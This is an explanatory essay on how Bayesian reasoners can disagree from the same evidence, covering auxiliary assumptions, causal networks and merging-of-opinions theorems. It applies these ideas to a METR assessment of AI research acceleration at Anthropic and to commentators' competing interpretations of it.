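An auxiliary assumption connects a hypothesis to the evidence without being part of the hypothesis. Trust in a source is a common example. Suppose an AI company announces that its models now do most of its research. Anna and Ben each start with a 30% probability that AI research is accelerating itself, and they agree on how likely the announcement would be in each of four situations.

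| | Research is accelerating itself | Research is not accelerating itself |
|---|---|---|
| The company is candid | 80% | 10% |
| The company is promoting itself | 50% | 90% |

The 90% chance of boasting when progress is slow reflects a suspicion that a self-promoting company boasts most when it needs to reassure investors. Anna thinks the company is 90% likely to be candid, which gives her a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and raises her probability to 65%. Ben thinks it is only 10% likely to be candid, which gives him a ratio of 0.65 and lowers his probability to 22%.

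Distrust alone would not make the announcement backfire. If Ben thought a self-promoting company would make the announcement 90% of the time whether or not it was true, his probability would rise slightly. It backfires only if he thinks the company is more likely to make the claim when it is false.

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) looked for this kind of backfire in beliefs about climate change. In 2013 they surveyed 325 people in the United States and 400 in Australia. About half the participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They measured every participant's support for free markets, as a proxy for worldview, along with their trust in climate scientists and their beliefs about the climate.

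Participants who read the message put agreement among scientists at 91% on average, compared with 57% for those who had not read it. In Australia, the message also increased acceptance of human-caused warming, most of all among supporters of free markets. In the United States, it made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept human-caused warming and less trusting of climate scientists.

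Cook and Lewandowsky then fitted a Bayesian network to the answers. In their network, worldview affects both belief in human-caused warming and trust in scientists, and those two affect whether a person expects scientists to agree. The network also estimated how likely people thought scientists were to report a consensus if humans were not causing warming and the scientists were untrustworthy. That probability was 0.84 for the American sample and 0.48 for the Australian one. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would manufacture a consensus. For someone who expects that, hearing about the consensus is no reason to believe in human-caused warming.

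For the 0.84 to produce a backfire, the distrustful person must also think a consensus is less likely if the warming is real than if it is not, as with Ben and the AI company. The fitted American figure for the probability of a consensus if the warming is real was below 0.05. This is hard to explain, since untrustworthy scientists would have little reason to hide agreement about something true. Few people accept human-caused warming while distrusting climate scientists, so the data probably do little to constrain this figure.

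The experimental evidence for a backfire is also modest. The message had small effects on climate beliefs, and the crucial difference between countries narrowly passed the usual threshold of statistical significance on one measure and narrowly missed it on a related one. Another American study, by van der Linden and colleagues, found that a consensus message moved conservatives toward the consensus more than it moved liberals. Cook and Lewandowsky could not explain why their two countries differed, and they leave open whether it is rational to expect a manufactured consensus. Their model shows how a Bayesian could react as some of the Americans did, but it doesn't establish whether those Americans reasoned that way.

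### Protecting a core belief

When a prediction fails, scientists can also blame an auxiliary assumption instead of the theory. In the 19th century, the orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory of gravity. Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets, and a year later astronomers found Neptune by telescope. Le Verrier then explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. He died believing in Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

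Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses these cases to ask how much blame each assumption should take. Let h be the core belief and a the auxiliary, and suppose that they jointly rule out some observation d, which is certain to occur if either of them is false. If d occurs, a formula that Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens gives the new probability of the core belief:

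P(h given d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a given h)] / [1 − P(a given h) × P(h)]

Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to an intelligence explosion happening eventually, and a 50% probability to its starting before 2028 if it happens at all. If 2028 arrives without one, their probability of an eventual explosion falls only to 82%, because the failed prediction counts mostly against the date. If they had been 90% sure of the date, it would fall to 47%. It can therefore be rational to keep the core belief after a failed prediction, but only for people who were unsure of the auxiliary beforehand. Someone who confidently announces a date and later says it never mattered is using a different P(a given h) from the one they started with.

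Someone who expects slow change can respond in the same way. If one industry adopts AI very quickly, they can keep their general thesis and conclude that the industry was unusual. Again, how far they can reasonably do this depends on how typical they thought the industry was beforehand.

In Gershman's account, people can't invent excuses without limit, because each excuse is an auxiliary hypothesis that needs a reasonable prior probability of its own. If three surprising findings need three independent excuses, each with a 20% probability, the probability that all three hold is 0.8%. A single excuse that covers all three findings can still have a probability of 20%. This helps explain the appeal of blanket claims such as "AI companies exaggerate". Gershman describes a similar strategy in attacks on the news media and climate science, which aim to discredit the whole "measurement device" rather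 than any particular report.

A core belief is as robust as the formula implies only if people consider few auxiliaries probable and those few predict the evidence almost with certainty. Gershman cites evidence that people do think this way. For example, four-year-olds who see a cause work only some of the time tend to infer that something hidden is blocking it, rather than attribute the failures to chance. But researchers still dispute whether people protect their beliefs for Bayesian reasons. Mandelbaum argues that belief change works more like a "psychological immune system", which protects a person's sense of self. Gershman accepts that motivated reasoning exists and claims only that stubbornness alone doesn't prove someone is engaging in it.

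If Gershman is right, challenging someone's core belief directly will achieve little while their auxiliary hypotheses are intact. A second, more impressive announcement from the AI company will not change Ben's mind, but evidence that its past announcements were accurate might.

### Can a larger network absorb every difference?

A Bayesian could treat Clara's missing arrow as a difference in priors by adding a yes-or-no variable to the network for whether faster research speeds up social change. Ben is certain that it does, while Clara might now give it a probability of 5%. They would then share a network again and differ only in their prior for that variable.

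This is mathematically correct for arrows between variables that both people recognise, because a network without an arrow is equivalent to one that has the arrow but gives the second variable the same probabilities whatever the first variable's value. Jern and colleagues even represent whole worldviews as nodes. In a 1975 study by Daniel Batson, people read a story in which church leaders covered up evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Strong Christians became more certain of their faith, and weaker ones became less certain. Jern and colleagues suggest that people with a Christian worldview expect challenges to their faith if it is true, while people with a secular worldview do not. They set the probability of the Christian worldview at 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. With their figures, the story raises Alice's belief that Jesus is the son of God from 82% to 87% and lowers Bob's from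 18% to 14%.

But the new variable responds to evidence differently from the weights on early and late bottlenecks. When the pace of research doubles, Clara's probability of a transformation rises from 10.4% to 11.3%, but her 5% for the arrow does not change, because the doubling is equally probable whether or not research affects society. News about research alone therefore cannot bring her and Ben closer on that question. By contrast, a single doubling began to correct the weights on the bottleneck models. Calling both differences "priors" is accurate, but it hides that they respond to different evidence.

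The larger network is also much harder to fill in. Ten doubtful arrows give 1,024 combinations, each needing a prior and its own tables. For an arrow from AI research to social change, people would have to take these numbers from analogies with electricity or the internet, and they disagree partly about which analogies apply.

With enough freedom to add background variables to a network, an analyst can describe almost any pair of reactions as Bayesian after the fact. Jern and colleagues argue that some patterns are still irrational under any network, such as a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether it lands on red, black or green. Gershman adds that if researchers measure a person's priors and likelihoods independently, Bayes' rule permits only one conclusion, which they can compare with the one the person reaches. When such checks have been possible, people have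 typically used both their priors and the evidence, but not in exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule requires. A larger network is therefore a testable account of a disagreement only when someone has measured its probabilities independently. Without those measurements, an analyst's ability to draw the network does not show that either side is reasoning with it.

The reduction also needs variables that both sides can state. It works for Ben and Clara because they mean the same thing by "research" and "transformation", but it would not settle the dispute over what "superintelligence" means.

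Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, separates the two levels for practical reasons. In this framework, people who share a model of the world may still reach different conclusions because they trust different kinds of evidence, consider more or fewer alternatives, need more or less evidence to change their minds, or look further ahead. They can often resolve such differences by agreeing on how to reason. But these habits also affect what people read and which new information they take in, so two people who began with the same model can end up with different ones. Agreeing on how to reason may then no longer be enough.

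Takahashi illustrates the framework with debates over AI regulation, in which people drew opposite conclusions from the same incident reports and benchmark results. The example is stylised and does not measure how often either kind of difference occurs. When people's models have diverged, Takahashi recommends looking for an observation to which the two models give clearly different probabilities. For Ben and Clara, that observation would have to cover research and society together, such as whether industries reorganise faster once they have access to much better AI.

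## One body of evidence read through several models

In the example with Anna, Ben and Clara, the pace of AI progress doubled although computing power grew no faster than before. On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, reported something very similar about Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Several people then publicly interpreted the finding and reached quite different conclusions.

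### What METR found

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. The team was equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the company's unreleased systems. They therefore relied on records and on what researchers told them.

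The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
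| Alternative ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The overall judgement also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The judgement applies to tasks that someone can define clearly and grade.

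METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

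AI was not yet contributing very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts this conclusion among the most important.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

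### Updating on a verdict

Because of the redactions, most readers have to update mainly on METR's verdict and only secondarily on the data behind it. How much the verdict should move them depends on how likely they think METR would have been to reach it if AI were not speeding up research much. METR disclosed two relevant facts: a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A reader who discounts the verdict entirely still has the public scores, but the alternative analyses start at 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration.

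Besides trusting METR to different degrees, readers differed in how much of the news they had expected. Mowshowitz made only minor updates because the companies had been saying much the same for months, and he was surprised that others were surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Under Bayes' rule, someone who gave METR's finding an 80% chance in advance cannot multiply the probability of any hypothesis by more than 1.25 (1 divided by 0.8), while someone who gave it a 10% chance could multiply the probability of some hypothesis by as much as 10. A person may therefore react little because they were already convinced or because they find the evidence weak.

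### Two, or just under two

Some of the dispute is about how to describe the numbers. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

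The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic also nearly agreed about the number, but described it differently.

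A second dispute is about which line to draw through the scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump could be a one-off gain from a larger model, while we would expect a lasting change of slope if AI were speeding up research. From public models alone, someone could argue that there was only a jump. Mowshowitz and dprkay both think that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

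A Bayesian can handle this kind of difference easily, because both sides accept the same points on the graph and each line gives those points a definite probability. The choice between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder, because it depends on which developers belong in the comparison. METR suggests that the scores may understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

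### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in the speed of the researchers.

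The first step is to separate software from hardware. AI capabilities improve because companies use more training compute and better algorithms get more out of each unit of it. If each source normally supplies half of the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of growth to double. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

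The second step separates the researchers' work from the computing power they need for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that the two inputs are about equally important:

pace of software progress = (research labour)^½ × (computing power for experiments)^½

If AI raises only the first input, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

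The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, which the exponent β represents in the research equation. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible. Each researcher would then seem to live through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is a much larger benefit than having ten times as many colleagues.

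The result depends heavily on the exponent of one half. If labour matters less and its exponent is a quarter, the second step gives 16 to 81 times as much labour instead of 4 to 9. Someone who believes that experiments matter this much has to either accept an increase that large or conclude that AI did not cause most of the acceleration. Cotra and this sceptic would have the same causal diagram but disagree about a number in it.

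Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic report a roughly 12-fold benefit, close to the inferred 10, but this match adds little support for the inferred figure. The 12 comes from informal polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though they were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are.

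In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff the equivalent of four times as fast at everything, but said that real evidence of this would radically shorten its author's timelines. In a Bayesian disagreement, the two sides are supposed to agree in this way on what an observation would mean before anyone makes it. Cotra's estimate meets the fourfold threshold, but it comes from the formula rather than from a direct measurement of how fast people work, so someone who rejects the formula can accept the threshold and deny that Anthropic has reached it.

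### Eight times as much code

Direct evidence about researchers is also open to more than one reading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code as they had between 2021 and 2025. It cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

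In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase would imply for a researcher's total output. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with them. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with code, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. It is uncertain how easily code can replace other work, such as thinking about results, and two opposite accounts fit the data.

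| | Code is a poor substitute for other work | Code is a good substitute for other work |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in code per hour of coding | 23 times | 4.2 times |
| Share of time now spent coding | 17% | 95% |
| Increase in total code | 8 times | 8 times |
| Increase in a researcher's total output | 2.75 times | 3.07 times |

In the first account, AI makes coding so quick that people spend most of their time on other things. In the second, the gain per hour is much smaller, but coding has become so worthwhile that people do little else. Researchers would experience the two very differently, but output would increase by nearly the same amount.

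The two accounts agree partly by luck. Kwa shows that the effect of substitutability nearly cancels when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), and the eightfold increase is close to that. With a 30-fold increase, the two accounts would give quite different answers. So models with different structures can agree on one prediction and disagree on another. Anthropic could also distinguish the accounts by asking its researchers how they spend their time.

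The assumption about the value of a line matters more. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, which Kwa calls a "sketchy" central estimate, the eightfold increase becomes 4.4-fold. In a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code, the gain in a researcher's output then falls to a factor of between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value because doing so has become easy, or because they enjoy it. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

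OpenAI's figures on its own researchers add to this doubt. In November 2026, another forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that code per contributor had risen about eightfold, as at Anthropic, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's conclusion, reasoning that two companies with similar models should get similar benefits from them. The extra code might be worth little, or computing power might limit the number of experiments. Each experiment might also have become more ambitious, in which case the count would understate progress. All three explanations are sub-models of the same process, and people who weight them differently will draw different conclusions from the same figures.

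### Which part of the loop to update

Tom Davidson of Forethought separates how soon AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating, two questions that many readers had merged. His earlier model gave a median r just above the threshold for an explosion. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the evidence strongly supports shorter timelines and moderately supports an explosion.

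The second conclusion comes from dividing the feedback loop into three stages. Higher scores on the capabilities index bring more research labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort brings higher scores. Davidson revised the first stage most. About two years' worth of progress on the index had produced far more labour than Davidson would have expected.

A shortage of computing power for experiments would matter at the second stage. On the most extreme view, extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. METR's finding counts against this view, because the pace of progress roughly doubled, mostly thanks to AI in METR's judgement, while growth in training compute did not speed up. On more moderate views, computing power limits the speed-up only at several times today's pace. A doubling is about as likely on these views as on a model with no bottleneck,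 so the finding does not help us choose between them.

The extreme and moderate bottleneck views that Davidson describes resemble the early and late bottlenecks in Anna and Ben's example, so here too the size of a reader's update depends on which one they favoured beforehand. Davidson first wrote, on 12 November, that the speed-up "rules out" strong bottleneck views, but six days later revised this to say that it counts against only the most extreme of them.

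Even the weaker statement assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration. If it did not, Davidson argues, the doubling is evidence about the third stage instead, because the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. A reader who doubts the first stage should therefore revise their view of the third more.

Suppose Anna thinks it 80% likely that AI adds a lot of research labour, and Ben thinks it only 10% likely. Both give a 30% chance that research effort has unusually high returns, and both treat the two questions as independent. They agree that a doubling had an 80% chance if at least one of these things is true and a 10% chance if neither is. (As before, the figures are illustrative.)

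| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds a lot of labour, before the news | 80% | 10% |
| AI adds a lot of labour, after the news | 91% | 22% |
| Research has high returns, before the news | 30% | 30% |
| Research has high returns, after the news | 34% | 67% |

Ben, who is sceptical about AI's contribution, changes his mind much more about the returns to research. If an explosion needs both conditions, its probability rises from 24% to 27% for Anna and from 3% to 7% for Ben. They agree on every likelihood and read the report very differently only because their priors about the first stage differ.

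Davidson's argument may not hold if some other input, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also grew much faster. Davidson allows for this, and the Anthropic researcher who credited hiring seems to have believed it. Davidson also warns that some algorithms may become useful only at larger scales of training, in which case research could slow down once the scale stops growing. METR found no serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, which counts a little against these worries, but it was not confident in that finding and most of the supporting analysis is hidden.

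### A different cause for the same doubling

In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models had begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) to think at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company had sped up once, so the second acceleration might be the same improvement in training arriving later at Anthropic, which would not require AI to have done much of the research.

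This is a disagreement about causal structure. In Cotra's model, AI labour speeds up progress, while in nostalgebraist's the speed-up comes mainly from a training method. But each side can easily state the other's hypothesis, and the two hypotheses make different predictions. A single improvement in training should raise the pace once and then leave it roughly steady, as OpenAI's was after 2024. If AI labour feeds back into research strongly enough, the pace should keep rising. METR combines the two explanations, holding that other factors contributed in late 2025 but that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up a year later.

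Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, is also useful. If Anthropic's loss had started to improve unusually fast in late 2025, reinforcement learning could not be the whole explanation. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, a month after METR's report, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Outsiders can now check for such a change without relying on the redacted evidence.

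### Benchmarks against work inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that benchmark scores measure the right thing. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can grade as success or failure, and real work is messier. Naam prefers figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of the tasks their AI systems can complete in actual use, measured by the time a person would need.

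At a success rate of 80%, Naam calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the benchmark method gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

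Naam published this on 21 November, after seeing METR's report. The argument hardly uses Anthropic's data, because the company has released much less detail than OpenAI. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. The argument therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic is ahead of the others, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum.

Naam and METR are mainly describing different things. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, and progress on those could double while AI remained unreliable at everything else. The two findings conflict only when someone uses benchmark scores to infer how much research AI can do, which is the first stage of Davidson's loop. If Naam is right, that stage is weaker than one would infer from the scores, and it becomes harder to explain how AI could have doubled the pace at Anthropic. Naam asks forecasters to update on the new data, which makes sense only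 if both sides share enough of a model for the data to count as evidence. On this evidence, Naam and the forecasters seem to have an ordinary disagreement about measurement.

### Automated tasks and faster progress

Arvind Narayanan raised a broader objection in late September 2026, more than a month before METR's report. He was responding to an earlier chart, in which Anthropic classified its research by how far AI had automated it. He summarized his objection as a chain of six things that people should not equate: delegating a task, automating a task, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement, and an intelligence explosion.

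Narayanan treats software engineering as a precedent for research. At many companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, but they still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are. In research, he likewise expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans do the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. Humans would therefore remain a bottleneck even if AI could do every specified task.

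Narayanan also points to a paradox in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas converge. The argument would hold even if AI agents became good at creative research, which Narayanan thinks might happen soon.

METR's finding is evidence about whether automation speeds up progress. If METR is right, Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks doubled, mostly because of AI, before AI could do the most important research by itself. That would mean progress can speed up a great deal while the human bottleneck remains. Narayanan's precedent suggested a moderate effect on output and an unclear effect on results. Anyone who still relies on it has to either argue that AI's share of the speedup was lower or explain why research differs from ordinary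 software work.

But Narayanan also holds that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so people measure productivity and optimise for the wrong thing. On that view, a faster rise in benchmark scores is not yet evidence of faster progress. This disagreement about how to describe the evidence is harder to resolve than the dispute about where to draw a line through the scores. Narayanan's view keeps METR's data from counting against the argument, but it also means that no current measurement could show that progress has not sped up.

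Unlike the earlier links, the later ones depend on Narayanan's view that the bottlenecks are external. METR's report is about research inside one company, so it provides little evidence about this view. The disagreement over the later links is about causal structure, as it was between Ben and Clara.

### Evidence that is not supposed to matter

A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected evidence that seemed to favour their view. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people, and some moved closer to the normal technology view. In September, the two wrote in AI as Normal Technology that anyone who had moved for this reason might not have understood the thesis.

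This is the correct response on Narayanan and Kapoor's causal model. They expect institutions and users to set the pace of social change, so a disappointing AI model is about as probable if they are right as if they are wrong, and so is an impressive one. The likelihood ratio is close to 1 in both cases. The people who moved towards their conclusion after GPT-5 were relying on the rival causal model, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject and in which the speed of AI progress largely determines AI's effect on society.

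The episode also helps with the problem, raised by Gershman's work, of telling a genuine feature of someone's model from an excuse made after a failed prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor discounted news about capabilities when it supported their view, fourteen months before METR's report seemed to count against that view. This makes it more credible that the missing arrow was part of their model all along.

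METR's finding could still change their view somewhat, given their concession about recursive self-improvement. Suppose a reader who shares their view gives their thesis a 40% chance of failing if AI research becomes self-improving and a 20% chance otherwise. If METR's report raises this reader's probability of self-improvement from 30% to 50%, the probability that the thesis fails rises from 26% to 30%. In this invented example, a large update about research produces only a small one about society.

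One exception could make the effect larger. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal technology framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A doubling in the pace of progress at one company might be the start of a discontinuity or just a faster version of the existing trend. Until Narayanan and his critics agree on what pace, or what change in pace, would count as a discontinuity, they cannot say how probable METR's finding was under each view.

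## Whether a missing hypothesis is just a prior of zero

Adding one yes-or-no variable let Ben and Clara share a network and differ only in a prior. A Bayesian can try the same with whole hypothesis spaces. If this always works, rival models are an extreme case of rival priors, and the standard account covers the AI dispute.

### Putting both lists together

Suppose Anna considers only models A1 and A2, while Ben considers only B1 and B2. Each model gives a probability to every course that events might take, such as the next twenty years of benchmark scores, adoption figures and accidents. Anna's forecast for any event E is a weighted average over her two models:

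P(E) = P(A1) × P(E given A1) + P(A2) × P(E given A2)

If all four models go on one list and Anna gives B1 and B2 a prior of zero, her forecast stays the same, because the two new terms in the sum are multiplied by zero. Her later forecasts stay the same too, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by a likelihood and rescales the weights to sum to 1, which leaves a zero at zero. The same holds for Ben if he gives A1 and A2 a prior of zero. The long list therefore reproduces every forecast that either of them would have made from a short one. On the long list they share every hypothesis and every likelihood, so they can differ only in their priors.

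The long list, like the larger network, works only if both sides mean the same thing by the events it covers. It also reproduces only Anna's forecasts, so a model she has rejected looks the same as one she has never thought of.

Within those limits the argument is valid, but a prior of zero differs from a very small one because no evidence can raise it under Bayes' rule. Ten independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 4, like the shutdown finding in the first example, would raise a probability of one in a million to roughly even odds. To change a zero, Anna has to depart from Bayes' rule and assign the model some probability herself, and the rule does not tell her how much.

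Merging two lists of hypotheses also doesn't ensure that the result contains the truth. Only a list of every possible history of the universe would do that, and Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian theory, thought it hopeless to reason with one. Mailath and Samuelson quote his alternative of using "modest little worlds" suited to the problem.

### When opinions merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the theorem behind the hope that evidence will end disagreement. Suppose Anna and Ben watch the same endless stream of observations. If Ben rules out nothing that Anna thinks possible, Anna should be certain that their opinions will merge. If Anna also rules out nothing that Ben thinks possible, Ben should be certain of it too. Their opinions merge if the largest difference between their probabilities for any event about the future shrinks to zero.

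Disagreement can shrink slowly. *Merging of Opinions*, a QuantEcon economics lecture, simulates a sceptic who at first gives heads an 11% chance and an optimist who gives it 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart. But the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event is still 23 percentage points, down from 99. For example, they still disagree about whether the long-run share of heads will be above or below about 64%. By the lecture's approximation, it would take nearly 14,000 tosses to reduce the largest gap to 5 points.

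The theorem also guarantees less than it seems to, because the certainty is only Anna's and Ben's own. QuantEcon points out that the theorem does not cover this simulation. The sceptic and the optimist each spread their probability smoothly over all possible rates, so they give zero probability to the rate being exactly 0.65, and a different theorem is needed to explain why they converge. Some zeros therefore result from spreading probability over a continuum rather than from dogmatism.

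If Ben rules out only some of what Anna thinks possible, Anna should expect unlimited shared evidence either to merge their opinions or to drive them as far apart as possible, so that one of them is certain of some event that the other considers impossible. It would be incoherent for her to expect the difference to settle anywhere in between. Nielsen and Stewart call this the Consensus-or-Polarization Law in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. For example, suppose Anna gives 70% to a model on which a coin is fair and 30% to one on which it lands heads 70% of the time. Ben gives some weight to the fair model and some to a heads rate of 90%, but none to Anna's second model. Anna should then expect their opinions to merge with probability 70% and to end up as far apart as possible with probability 30%.

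Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires people to meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. They see no principled way to decide whose zeros everyone else should adopt, and in large enough hypothesis spaces everyone must have some. They also discuss the philosopher John Earman's suggestion that shared decisions about zeros help define a scientific community. On that view, two camps with different zeros would be two communities. But the condition would then hold within any community by definition, so it could not explain why the members agree.

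The theorem's condition is a poor measure of how deeply people disagree. Two people fail it if one gives an event a probability of zero and the other gives it one in a million, but two people at 1% and 99% can meet it. In the AI debate, a sceptic at exactly zero and a sceptic at one in a million would probably support the same policies. Both would disagree much more in practice with someone at 20%, although only the sceptic at zero would fail the condition when paired with that person.

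### A coin that neither side describes correctly

Merging also doesn't show that the shared opinion is true. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied reasoners whose hypothesis space is misspecified, meaning it does not contain the truth. As observations accumulate, their probability concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, calls the "best available approximations" to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much larger families of models.

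Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ben considers only heads rates of 0.5 and 0.9, Anna considers only 0.2 and 0.7, and each starts with equal weights. To find which model is closest, we can work out how much evidence a model with heads rate q loses to the true rate on an average toss:

decibans lost per toss = 10 × [0.6 × log(0.6/q) + 0.4 × log(0.4/(1 − q))]

The logarithms are to base 10. Statisticians call this quantity, up to the choice of units, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

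| Heads rate in the model | Who considers it | Decibans lost per toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Anna | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | Ben | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | Anna | 0.098 |
| 0.9 | Ben | 1.35 |

After 100 tosses with 60 heads, Ben favours a heads probability of 0.5 over 0.9 by more than a trillion to one, and Anna favours 0.7 over 0.2 even more strongly. From then on, he gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads and she gives it 70%. They will disagree forever, although both see every toss and update perfectly. By Nielsen and Stewart's law, both should have expected this from the start, because their lists have no model in common.

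Applying Bayes' rule doesn't show either of them that something is missing from their list. A fair coin produces 600 or more heads in 1,000 tosses less than once in a billion attempts, and a coin with a heads rate of 0.7 produces 600 or fewer about as rarely, so anyone who looked at the tally would suspect that both lists were incomplete. But Bayes' rule only compares the models on a list with one another, so Ben's confidence in 0.5 keeps rising even as the record looks less and less like a fair coin's.

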